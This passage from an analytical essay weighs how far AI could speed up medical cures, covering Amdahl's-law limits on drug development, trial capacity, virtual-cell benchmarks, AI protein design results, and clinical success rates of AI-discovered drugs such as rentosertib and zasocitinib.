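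Regulation is her other institutional example. A drug that works very well in 30% of patients and does nothing for the rest may fail its trial because the average benefit is too small. Companies can avoid this if they know in advance who will respond. Genentech did this in the 1990s by testing Herceptin in women whose breast tumours made too much of a protein called HER2. Finding such a group takes data and analysis, so AI could help remove part of what looks like a regulatory obstacle.

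### Who doubts the help and who doubts the date

Of the critics here, Javorsky comes closest to denying that superintelligence would do much for medicine, but she is enthusiastic about AI built for particular medical tasks and wants money to go there instead. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also rejects the idea that superintelligence would easily cure diseases. It points out that AI learned to make art from billions of examples of art, not just from papers about art. A commenter replied that a superintelligence could run trillions of tiny experiments on chips. Those experiments would produce a lot of data about cells, but much less about how people age.

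The AI critic Gary Marcus mostly agrees with Javorsky, but in *F Cancer* he says she underrates the need for better algorithms. He evidently thinks a lack of the right kind of intelligence is part of the problem.

Most of the doctors and executives who objected to Amodei's video rejected his deadline. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects their replies. Topol called curing all these diseases in ten years "impossible" but added that he is very optimistic about what AI will do for health. In his essay, he expects AI to combine scans, genes, blood tests and medical records to identify people at high risk many years before they fall ill, so that doctors can prevent the disease. Delphi-2M, a model trained on the records of 400,000 UK Biobank participants, already predicts illnesses up to 20 years ahead with surprising accuracy. But Topol says that nobody has yet assembled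 the global collection of patient data that he wants. He said in GEN's *Machines Bring Efficiency and Empathy* that his biggest mistake over the years was to expect change in medicine sooner than it came.

Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, is more doubtful about how much AI can do. He called Amodei's forecast "not likely", because the map of biology is "still largely a blank page" and proof from randomised trials in people takes longest. He expects "steady and incremental" progress. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in March he had said language models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry, and that predicting a protein's structure is perhaps a thousandth of the kinds of problem in drug discovery. His remark about language models no longer holds for protein design, where Claude has matched or beaten leading experts. His point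 about protein structure is still a fair warning against judging all of drug discovery by the part where AI has succeeded most.

Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former minister, also objected to the ten-year timeframe, Constantin reports. He doesn't seem to think AI is weak, since he warned in Gaugele's interview *KI kann sehr bald terroristisch nutzbare Substanzen entwickeln* that AI could very soon develop substances that terrorists could use. The two views are consistent because terrorists don't need to run clinical trials.

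Other replies were closer to Amodei's view. The physician Rod Wong, who calls himself an AI bull, expects drug development to become much faster but says that companies can't skip steps such as animal tests, manufacturing and trials. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer company, thinks a realistic goal is to turn advanced cancer into a disease that people live with, like HIV. That would control the cancer without curing it, but it would still save many lives.

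Many of the cures may still come if these critics are right, perhaps in the 2040s or 2050s. Javorsky argues that superintelligence would add little even then, unless people also collected better data and changed how they pay for medicine. The evidence on how long cures take supports the first view well. Her stronger claim depends on data and incentives staying as bad as they are now.

### How one slow stage limits the whole

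The argument about time has a simple mathematical form. Let the whole path from idea to approved drug take one unit of time, and suppose AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the faster share now takes p/k. The new total is (1 − p) + p/k, so the whole path becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help little when part of a program has to run in sequence.

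Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including six years of testing in humans. If AI does the other six years of work ten times as fast, the drug takes 6.6 years, so development is 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI does that work instantly, the drug still takes six years, so development can be at most twice as fast unless AI also shortens the testing.

| Share of the path that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
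|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

To make drug development ten times faster, AI has to accelerate more than 90% of the process. A speed-up that large depends heavily on Amodei's view that a very effective drug could get through human testing in about a year. Even if he is right, a 12-year process would have to shrink to 1.2 years, which leaves about ten weeks for everything else, including experiments on cells and animals.

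The formula assumes that the slow share stays fixed, and part of it won't. Human testing includes months of recruitment and paperwork that AI could cut. But Teslo objects that improving a drug's odds of working doesn't make it quicker to prove that it works.

### Thousands of treatments at once

Optimists can accept all of this and still expect a century of progress in a decade. The formula limits how much faster each treatment can be developed, but not how many can be finished each year. If AI designed thousands of excellent drugs in 2028 and each needed six years of testing, they could all arrive in 2034, two years before Amodei's deadline.

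To test that many drugs, companies would need far more money, patients and trial sites. At today's success rate of about one in 15, launching 790 new drugs a year, ten times as many as in 2025, would require nearly 12,000 candidates to enter Phase I every year. Estimates of the cost per approved drug, including failures, range from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion, so 790 would cost $0.8 trillion to $2.1 trillion a year. That is a huge sum, but Javorsky herself puts private spending on the race to superintelligence at $540 billion in 2026, so investors can raise money on nearly that scale when they expect a return.

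If fewer drugs failed, companies would need to test fewer candidates. In Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, an employee of Noetik, a company that uses AI to match cancer drugs to patients, says that 95% of cancer drugs fail and hopes to cut this to 70%. The share that succeed would then rise from 5% to 30%, so the same number of candidates would yield six times as many drugs, even if trials ran no faster. If all drugs did as well, companies would need only about 2,600 candidates a year to get 790 approvals. Noetik has not yet shown that it can cut the failure rate this far.

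Patients are harder to find than money. Javorsky says that companies can flood the system with new molecules but "can't scale people", or the tumour samples that come from them. Trials for common diseases could recruit more patients, since fewer than one in ten American adults with cancer join a treatment trial. But for a disease with a few hundred patients worldwide, two or three trials may enrol everyone who is willing and well enough to take part. A patient can usually test only one new drug at a time. Each trial also needs doctors and nurses to treat the volunteers and watch for harm, and training these staff takes years.

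Parallel testing helps least when each treatment builds on the results of the last. In 1948 the American doctor Sidney Farber reported that a drug had produced remissions in children with acute leukaemia, but the children relapsed within months. Remissions grew longer as other doctors found more drugs and combined them. Then many children relapsed in the brain, which the drugs had hardly reached. Doctors learned how much this mattered only because the earlier treatments had kept children alive long enough for it to happen. They added treatment for the brain and adjusted the doses and combinations in one trial after another. Five-year survival among children with the most common form has risen from about 10% in the early 1960s to about 90% now.

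If each round of learning needs five years of follow-up, only two rounds fit in a decade. Doctors could in principle have skipped rounds by testing every drug combination at once. But ten drugs, each left out or given at a low or a high dose, can be combined in 59,049 ways. Testing each combination on 100 children would take almost six million patients, and only about 3,000 American children develop this leukaemia each year. A superintelligence might rule out nearly all the combinations before anyone tested them, if it could predict from existing knowledge how they would work in a child.

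## Whether reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

A superintelligence could skip many rounds of testing if it could work out the results in advance. AI has already done this for one large problem in biology, predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and the company has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

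### Why AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold's developers had a large and fairly clean collection of data. It included the 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank and the sequences of many related proteins. These sequences show which parts of a protein have changed together during evolution, and such parts often touch. The developers also had a precisely defined goal, to predict the position of each atom.

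Finally, they had a reliable way to check their answers. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can train a model on the answers beforehand.

Researchers who want to predict what happens in cells, tissues or patients have much less to work with.

| | Data | What to predict | How to check |
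|---|---|---|---|
| Protein shape | About 170,000 measured structures | Positions of atoms | Compare with a new structure |
| Cell | Millions of cells, but few experiments that alter them on purpose | Activity of some 20,000 genes, which varies with time and cell type | Run the experiment, in days or weeks |
| Tissue | Small samples, mostly from a single moment | How many kinds of cell affect one another | Use animals or laboratory-grown tissue, which may mislead |
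| Patient | Millions of records, but none for a new drug | Symptoms, function and survival | Run a trial, often for years |

Even bacteria are hard to predict. McCarty writes that if a biologist puts a plant gene into *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, nobody knows without trying whether the cell will make a working protein. *E. coli* has about 4,400 protein-coding genes, and scientists still don't know what hundreds of its genes do.

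The same experiment on living things can also produce different results. When scientists deleted the gene Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns, while the rest survived and looked normal. A model of these mice could estimate only each newborn's chance of dying, unless it included whatever caused the difference.

### What a better model is worth

Predictive validity is how well results in a model, such as a dish of cells or a mouse, predict results in humans. Researchers can express it as a correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

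In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that raising this correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

Suppose the benefits of candidate drugs in humans follow a bell curve, and a company picks the candidate that scores highest in its model. The best of 1,000 scores will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The drug's expected benefit in humans is that number multiplied by the correlation between the model's scores and the benefits in humans. The table gives the result in standard deviations above the average candidate.

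| Correlation with humans | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |

With a correlation of 0.5, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the expected benefit from 1.62 to 1.93. Testing only 1,000 but improving the correlation to 0.6 would do just as well. If the correlation starts at 0.3, improving it by 0.1 raises the expected benefit as much as testing almost a hundred times as many candidates. The benefit is proportional to the correlation, but the top score rises very slowly as candidates are added because extreme scores are rare.

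So AI could help enormously by improving the disease models used to test molecules, but if it only invents more molecules, it will help much less than their number suggests. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that drug developers used up the best models first. A dish of bacteria shows quite reliably whether an antibiotic kills them, so researchers soon found good antibiotics. Mice don't naturally get Alzheimer's disease, and the mouse models that researchers have built for it have predicted poorly what would work in patients.

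Nobody knows the correlation for most models. To measure it, researchers would have to give people many drugs that did badly in the model as well as those that did well, and companies rarely test the ones that did badly in people.

### Predicting how cells respond

Many teams are trying to build a virtual cell, a program that predicts how a cell will respond to a change. They often test these programs on experiments in which biologists turn one gene up or down and measure the activity of the others.

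Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with very simple rules. Their main data came from leukaemia cells in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes singly and 124 genes in pairs. The team trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested how well they predicted the effects of the other half.

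The simple rule for pairs added the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and another triples it, the rule predicts that together they will make it six times as active. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule.

The rule can't identify pairs whose combined effect differs from the sum. Only about 5,000 of 124,000 possible cases are like this, but they are where a sophisticated model ought to be useful. None of the seven models identified them any better than a rule that always predicts no change. In a separate test on genes missing from the training data, the models could not consistently do better than predicting the average response.

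Training on altered cells of a different type helped a lot, and a simple model trained this way consistently beat all the others. Training on huge collections of unaltered cells helped only a little. This supports the sceptics' view that the right data are missing, but it also suggests which data to collect.

Results since then have been mixed. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) describes a method that beat several simple ones. *The Delta Gap* (2026) found that a trivial linear model still outperformed every deep-learning model tested on one large dataset. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that the question is still open, and that the right measure of success depends on how people want to use the predictions.

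*OCCAM* (2026) shows how much a model's performance depends on the measure used. Its model was better than any simple rule at telling the effects of different gene changes apart, but led in only 5 of 12 comparisons overall. *OCCAM* also tested five deep-learning models, including its own, on an unfamiliar type of cell that other researchers had measured in a different way. The models' errors in predicting gene activity were 10 to 15 times as large as the error from assuming it wouldn't change.

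Cell biologists have been trying to set up their own version of CASP. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, ran a contest to predict the effects of gene changes, and more than 1,200 teams submitted results, according to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. Some contestants found that they could multiply their scores by stretching out the numbers in their predictions. A model can't learn much from such a score, because random data treated this way sometimes beat the top models, according to the blogger gmdbioinformatics (2025) in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*.

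Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that the company came 15th in the contest with a simple type of model from 1970. It concludes that, with relevant data, predictions of some effects can match laboratory results almost as closely as repeated experiments match each other. The organisers have made the task harder for 2026. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), entrants get no training set and must predict responses in six types of cell without having trained their models on altered cells of those types.

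Even a perfect score would apply only to cells in a dish. It wouldn't show how the same gene change affects an organ, or whether a patient feels better.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 AI models and human experts could predict the result of an experiment from its description, in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts wrote the 405 questions from papers that appeared after March 2025, too late for the models to have trained on them. The models got between 14% and 26% right and the human experts about 20%, so the best models did slightly better than people, but both were usually wrong.

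The experts were better, though, at judging which of their predictions were likely to be right. When they thought a result was impossible to predict without doing the experiment, their predictions were right about 5% of the time, and when they thought it was easy to predict, about 80%. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% at every level of confidence. A laboratory could sometimes skip an experiment by trusting a confident expert, but it can't do that with a model that is right a quarter of the time if nobody can tell which of its predictions are right.

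The strongest models in this test, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and newer ones may do much better. The questions may also be harder than predicting the results of everyday laboratory work, because scientists like to publish results that surprised them. *SciPredict* compared predictions with published results and involved no new experiments on cells, animals or people.

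### What AI has designed and found

AI has been more successful where a laboratory can test many answers cheaply. In November 2026 OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design small proteins to attach to five targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* says the models do this by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) showed signs of binding, including at least one for each target.

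RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, though the two tests may not have been equally hard. GPT-6 models did much better when they started from a working protein. OpenAI had them redesign the target-binding parts of six nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound.

Claude had a higher success rate in an earlier experiment, but it used specialised design programs throughout. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. None of the 90 designs for a large bacterial protein with a smooth surface clearly bound to it. Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, the protein that the arthritis drug Humira blocks, but Mythos Preview, the more capable model overall, failed, and Anthropic doesn't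 know why. If its researchers had relied on the models' general ability instead of testing the designs, they would have chosen the wrong model for TNFα.

An 11% success rate is higher than that of drug candidates, 6.7% of which get from Phase I to approval. A failed protein design also wastes far less time and money than a failed drug, because a laboratory can test hundreds of proteins at once and have the results in weeks. If each design has an 11% chance, ordering 30 of them gives a 97% chance of at least one success. Nobody can put 30 drugs into Phase III trials to find one that works. Prediction would therefore be most valuable in human trials, where the data are poorest.

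Both companies tested binding in the laboratory, not in animals or patients. Anthropic notes that such small proteins aren't a standard type of drug and that tight binding is only a first step towards one. Computer scores are even weaker evidence that a protein will be useful. OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion on a computer test of protein design, by 43.7% to 27.8%, but OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* called such tests "often of limited value" because higher scores may not lead to more useful proteins.

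According to Constantin, Anthropic's agents spent 21.5 hours searching a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins, without human input, to find the enzyme system that the company announced in September 2026. They filed 19 reports for scientists to read. The most interesting one described an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, found next to a row of repeated sequences in viruses that infect bacteria.

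Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it does anything with those RNAs, so it is much too early to call this a gene editor. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that a researcher in Copenhagen says he had already described the pattern in his unpublished doctoral work. If he is right, a human could find it too, though the agents needed less than a day.

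### Choosing better experiments

Optimists reasonably answer complaints about missing data by saying that AI can collect the data. A better scientist also needs fewer experiments to learn the same thing.

Suppose the loss of one gene out of 1,000 causes a defect, and nobody knows which gene it is. Switching them off one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average. A scientist could instead give each gene a ten-digit binary number and run ten experiments. The first would switch off every gene whose first digit is 1, the second every gene whose second digit is 1, and so on. Together, the ten results would give the number of the gene responsible, and all ten experiments could run at once.

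No cell would survive losing 500 genes, so biologists can't do exactly this. Still, it shows how much good design can reduce the number of experiments, even though it doesn't shorten any of them.

New measuring tools can help even more. Around 2016 several laboratories combined CRISPR with a method for reading gene activity in single cells, so one dish could hold cells with thousands of different alterations. In 2022 Joseph Replogle and colleagues used this approach to turn down nearly every active gene in a line of leukaemia cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested the cell models partly on these results, and training on data of this kind improved predictions most. AI that invented a few more tools like this would fill many of the gaps that sceptics complain about.

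Cheaper materials would also help. McCarty writes that the price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to $0.10, but stopped falling around 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about $300. If AI found a way to make DNA a hundred times cheaper, laboratories could test far more designs for the same money.

### What automated laboratories can speed up

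Robots already do much routine lab work, such as moving liquids and photographing cells. More recently, researchers have also let software choose the next experiment. In 2020 a team at the University of Liverpool had a mobile robot run 688 chemistry experiments in eight days. An algorithm used each batch of results to plan the next experiments, and the robot found a mixture six times as active as the one it started from.

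In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and had it look for a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. It tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40%. People still had to load the chemicals and improve the procedures.

Both projects suited robots because the steps hardly varied and a machine could read the result. Robots are much worse at surgery on a rat, or at noticing that a rubber gasket is ruining an experiment. In Anthropic's protein project, Claude chose the designs, but people ordered the tests and outside laboratories carried them out.

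Still, laboratories spend a lot of time waiting for people. Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from two instruments that check what a chemical is and how pure it is. Claude finished the analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. The laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement, which is a normal delay when chemists analyse samples one by one and have other work to do. AI could soon remove most delays of this kind without any new science.

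A superintelligence can do much less to speed up the growth of living cells. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, and human cells about once a day. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 doublings, which is less than seven hours for *E. coli* but nearly three weeks for human cells. Biologists who only need a microbe to copy DNA could switch to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. Human cells are harder to replace, because biologists use them for their resemblance to the patient's.

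Animal experiments take even longer. Laboratory mice live two to three years, and testing whether a drug lengthens their lives takes about as long. A laboratory can therefore run only about four such tests in a row in a decade, however many robots it has.

### What existing data could reveal

A superintelligence would start with a lot of data that nobody has fully used. *The Delta Gap* gives a rough idea of how much more it could learn from that data. One method predicted the effect of altering a gene by copying the known effects of genes that seemed similar, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the real results. The correlation would have been 0.59 if the method had always picked the right genes to copy. Better reasoning could therefore nearly triple the correlation without new experiments, although even the best matches would leave most of the variation unexplained.

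The medical literature probably contains treatments that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read papers describing changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood flow to the fingers. Other papers described roughly the opposite changes in people who ate fish oil. Nobody had connected the two, so he proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. An AI that had read every paper might find hundreds of such connections, many involving drugs that doctors already know to be safe.

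Genetic records are even better, because they contain the results of experiments that nobody could ethically run. In 2006 American researchers reported that people born with a broken copy of the gene PCSK9 had low cholesterol and far less heart disease. This strongly suggested that a drug to block the protein this gene makes would work, but it took a large trial, reported in 2017, to confirm that such a drug prevented heart attacks. With better reasoning, researchers might have found the link years before 2006, as soon as someone had collected the genetic data, but reasoning alone could not have established which dose of a new drug was safe.

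Existing data can't settle some questions because the data fit more than one explanation. For example, tau builds up in the brain as people with Alzheimer's disease decline. Tau may cause the decline, or something else may cause both. Genetics and animal studies can make one explanation more likely, but finding out whether lowering tau helps patients requires lowering it in patients and observing the results, as Biogen did with diranersen.

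The same goes for rare side effects of new molecules. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, about 30,000 people have to take it to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. AI might recognise the danger from similar drugs and avoid it. If no similar drug exists, the first evidence will come from the people who take it.

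## Whether medicines made with AI succeed more often in patients

If AI picks better targets and designs better molecules, the drugs it helps to make should fail less often in human trials. Optimists expect this to raise the success rate well above today's one in 15. Companies have been testing such drugs in people since 2015, but the evidence so far covers few drugs, and the results depend on which drugs count as made with AI.

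### What makes a drug an AI drug

Counting a drug as AI-made only if software largely chose its target or its molecule is more useful than counting any use of AI. Machine learning is so common in biomedical research that the broader definition would soon cover every new drug. Roland reports that in most of the AI programmes IQVIA checked, AI had found or designed the molecule, typically for a target scientists already knew. In fewer programmes it had identified the target, and in a handful it had done both. In some it had only chosen which disease or patients to treat.

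The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to discover a drug, so anyone counting these drugs has to decide which ones qualify. Haque and Sai-Palm, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, found 117 that had entered human trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 173 for early 2026.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, shows how hard it can be to decide whether a medicine was made with AI. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics assessed more than 13,000 compounds using both machine learning and physics-based simulation, which calculates how tightly a molecule should bind to a protein. Chemists used such simulations long before anyone called them AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, would not call zasocitinib the "first AI-approved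 drug", since the company identified the compound in 2020.

Moderna's cancer vaccine is a different kind of borderline case, because the company makes it separately for each patient. Technicians sequence the tumour, and an algorithm picks up to 34 of its mutations that the immune system is likely to recognise. In a Phase II trial of 157 people whose melanomas had been removed, adding the vaccine to a standard immunotherapy cut the risk of recurrence or death by 44%. Transformer calls it "a huge stretch" to credit AI with discovering the vaccine, since Moderna used fairly simple machine learning and began the work years before today's chatbots. The algorithm chooses what goes into each dose, but people invented the vaccine and worked out how to deliver it.

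### The first approval

In early September 2026, Westlake University in Hangzhou announced that China's drug regulator had approved Mprosevir, a pill for mild to moderate COVID-19 in adults. In the Chinese news report *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*, 刘 (2026) calls Mprosevir the country's first approved original drug developed with the help of AI. The approval is conditional, according to *Primer fármaco innovador de China desarrollado con ayuda de la IA* (2026). Conditional approval usually means that the regulator expects more evidence later.

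The team started with a mixture of 49 billion compounds, each carrying an identifying DNA tag. They added an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself, then read the tags of the compounds that stuck to it. AI helped set the conditions for this search, which left just over 100 candidates. A model then picked nine for chemists to make. Six of them strongly blocked the enzyme, and one of those six became the drug.

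AI saved the chemists from making and testing all 100, but physical screening ruled out most of the candidates. The enzyme was also a well-known target, with more than 100 drug projects worldwide by the end of 2025. 潮新闻's *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026) reports that the work took three and a half years from discovery to the end of clinical trials. It went faster because COVID-19 patients get better or worse within days. Approval came almost six and a half years after the team formed in March 2020.

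The FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug by 18 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Its decision on zasocitinib is due in mid-March 2027.

### Four successes in ten

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, made the first count of results. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials. Their broad definition included old drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. They reported success rates of 80 to 90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the underlying counts as 21 of 24 drugs in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II.

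Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI improves the success rate. With four successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 17% to 69%. If AI made no difference and each drug had the industry's average 28% chance of passing Phase II, at least four out of ten would still pass about 30% of the time. Researchers would need Phase II results for about 120 drugs to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 40% from one of 28%. Haque and Sai-Palm found only eight drugs made with AI that had completed Phase II, fewer than in the 2024 count because they used a different definition.

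The Phase I result is firmer. Its interval runs from 69% to 96%, which is well above the industry's recent average of 47%.

People also disagree about which average to compare the Phase II result with. Jayatunga and colleagues consider 40% similar to historic averages. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, the data company PitchBook compares that 40% with a current average of 29% and concludes that AI companies are ahead.

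IQVIA's newer comparison is fairer, because its staff verified that each programme had used AI and compared small companies with other small companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase I, a much higher share than in the comparison group. In Phase II, the two groups did about equally well. Too few AI programmes had finished Phase III to analyse. This sample is small too, and Roland gives no confidence intervals.

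The table uses these figures to estimate a drug's overall chance of success, assuming the usual success rates for Phase III and the regulator's review. The estimates are rough because the sources define success a little differently.

| | Phase I | Phase II | From Phase I to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 47.3% | 28.0% | 6.7% |
| IQVIA's AI programmes, with average Phase II results | 75% | 28% | 11% |
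| The 2024 count | 87.5% | 40% | 18% |

Uncertainty about Phase II alone means the 18% could be anywhere from about 7% to 30%. Even 11% would give companies 1.6 times as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, put the approval rate for AI-assisted drugs lower, at 8 to 12%, in line with the ordinary rate they use. Their estimate is also largely a guess, because so few of these drugs have completed Phase III.

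### Why Phase I says little about benefit

A drug can do well in Phase I without helping patients. AI can learn from thousands of earlier molecules how to design one that people tolerate and that stays in the body long enough, but a drug should pass Phase II only if acting on its target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes from the 2024 count that AI has become good at making molecules with the properties needed to pass Phase I but has not yet reduced the uncertainty about the biology.

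AI may not deserve all the credit for the Phase I results. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work with established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A company working on the same targets without AI might have done just as well. If the argument is right, an average result in Phase II is slightly disappointing, because drugs for well-understood targets should do better than average. But about half of the studies in the 2024 count were in cancer, one of the fields where drugs fail most.

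Much of the 2024 data also came from companies' own announcements, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out. Companies announce good results more readily than bad ones, so the true success rates may be lower.

### Rentosertib: a new target and a new molecule

Rentosertib has the best claim to be an AI-made drug. Insilico Medicine developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. The company's software chose a protein called TNIK as the target, which nobody had linked to fibrosis before, according to a lead investigator on a trial of the drug. The software then generated molecules to block TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to go from target to candidate drug, and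 that the drug was acceptably safe in a Phase I trial with 78 healthy people.

An early Phase II trial in China enrolled 71 patients, who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes it as a study of safety and tolerability, and lists liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare side effects. Doctors also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. According to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, this volume rose by 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

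The difference is striking because the standard drugs for this disease only slow the loss of lung capacity. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the averages a lot. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. In September 2026 the first patient received a dose in a Phase III trial that will treat about 320 people for a year. Its main results should come in October 2029.

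### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib is much further along. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation, and the Japanese company Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for it. In two Phase III trials, 69 to 71% of patients with psoriasis had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. Takeda also tested it against Sotyktu, which in 2022 became the first approved drug to block TYK2. Zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients and Sotyktu in 14%, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

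Both drugs act on the same protein, so the difference probably comes from the molecule. According to BioPharma Dive, Nimbus had long argued that its version was more selective, which would let doctors safely give higher doses. Better design can therefore make a drug more effective as well as safer, once someone has found the right target. Zasocitinib still isn't a cure, since psoriasis usually comes back when people stop taking drugs of this kind.

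GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, will be another test of drug design by AI. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, used AI to make it bind more tightly to a known target and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. Two Phase III trials of 786 people each should produce results in late 2028 or early 2029.

### The failures

Several AI companies have already had drugs fail in people.

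| Drug and developer | Disease | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | The developers dropped it after Phase I despite a good safety profile |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | It was safe in a trial of 91 adults but missed its goals for itch and inflammation |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | It missed its main goal, and a blood marker that should have fallen rose |
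| EXS21546, Exscientia | Cancer | The company doubted that any dose would do enough good without too much harm |
| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo, but the company later ended the programme |
| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Leukaemia | Two patients died because of the treatment in Phase I |

Drugs made with AI fail in the same ways as ordinary drugs. DSP-1181, which entered human trials in January 2020, is often called the first AI-designed drug to do so. IntuitionLabs reports that its early research took less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. The drug later failed, and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* cites this as a sign that faster discovery doesn't guarantee progress in the clinic.

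The failure of Verge's drug is more worrying for optimists, because Verge had used AI to find a target for the drug in a disease that researchers understand poorly. That is the harder problem, and AI would have to solve it to cure Alzheimer's disease. But neither this one failure nor the trial of rentosertib in 71 patients is enough to show whether the approach works.

### Genes as a guide to targets

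The best-tested way to choose drug targets is to use human genetic evidence, which doesn't require AI. Some gene variants that people are born with act much like a lifelong drug. A broken PCSK9 gene, for example, lowers cholesterol. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) checked 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease against known links between genes and diseases. Drugs whose targets had genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from Phase I to the market. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from inherited diseases, mostly those caused by a fault in a single gene.

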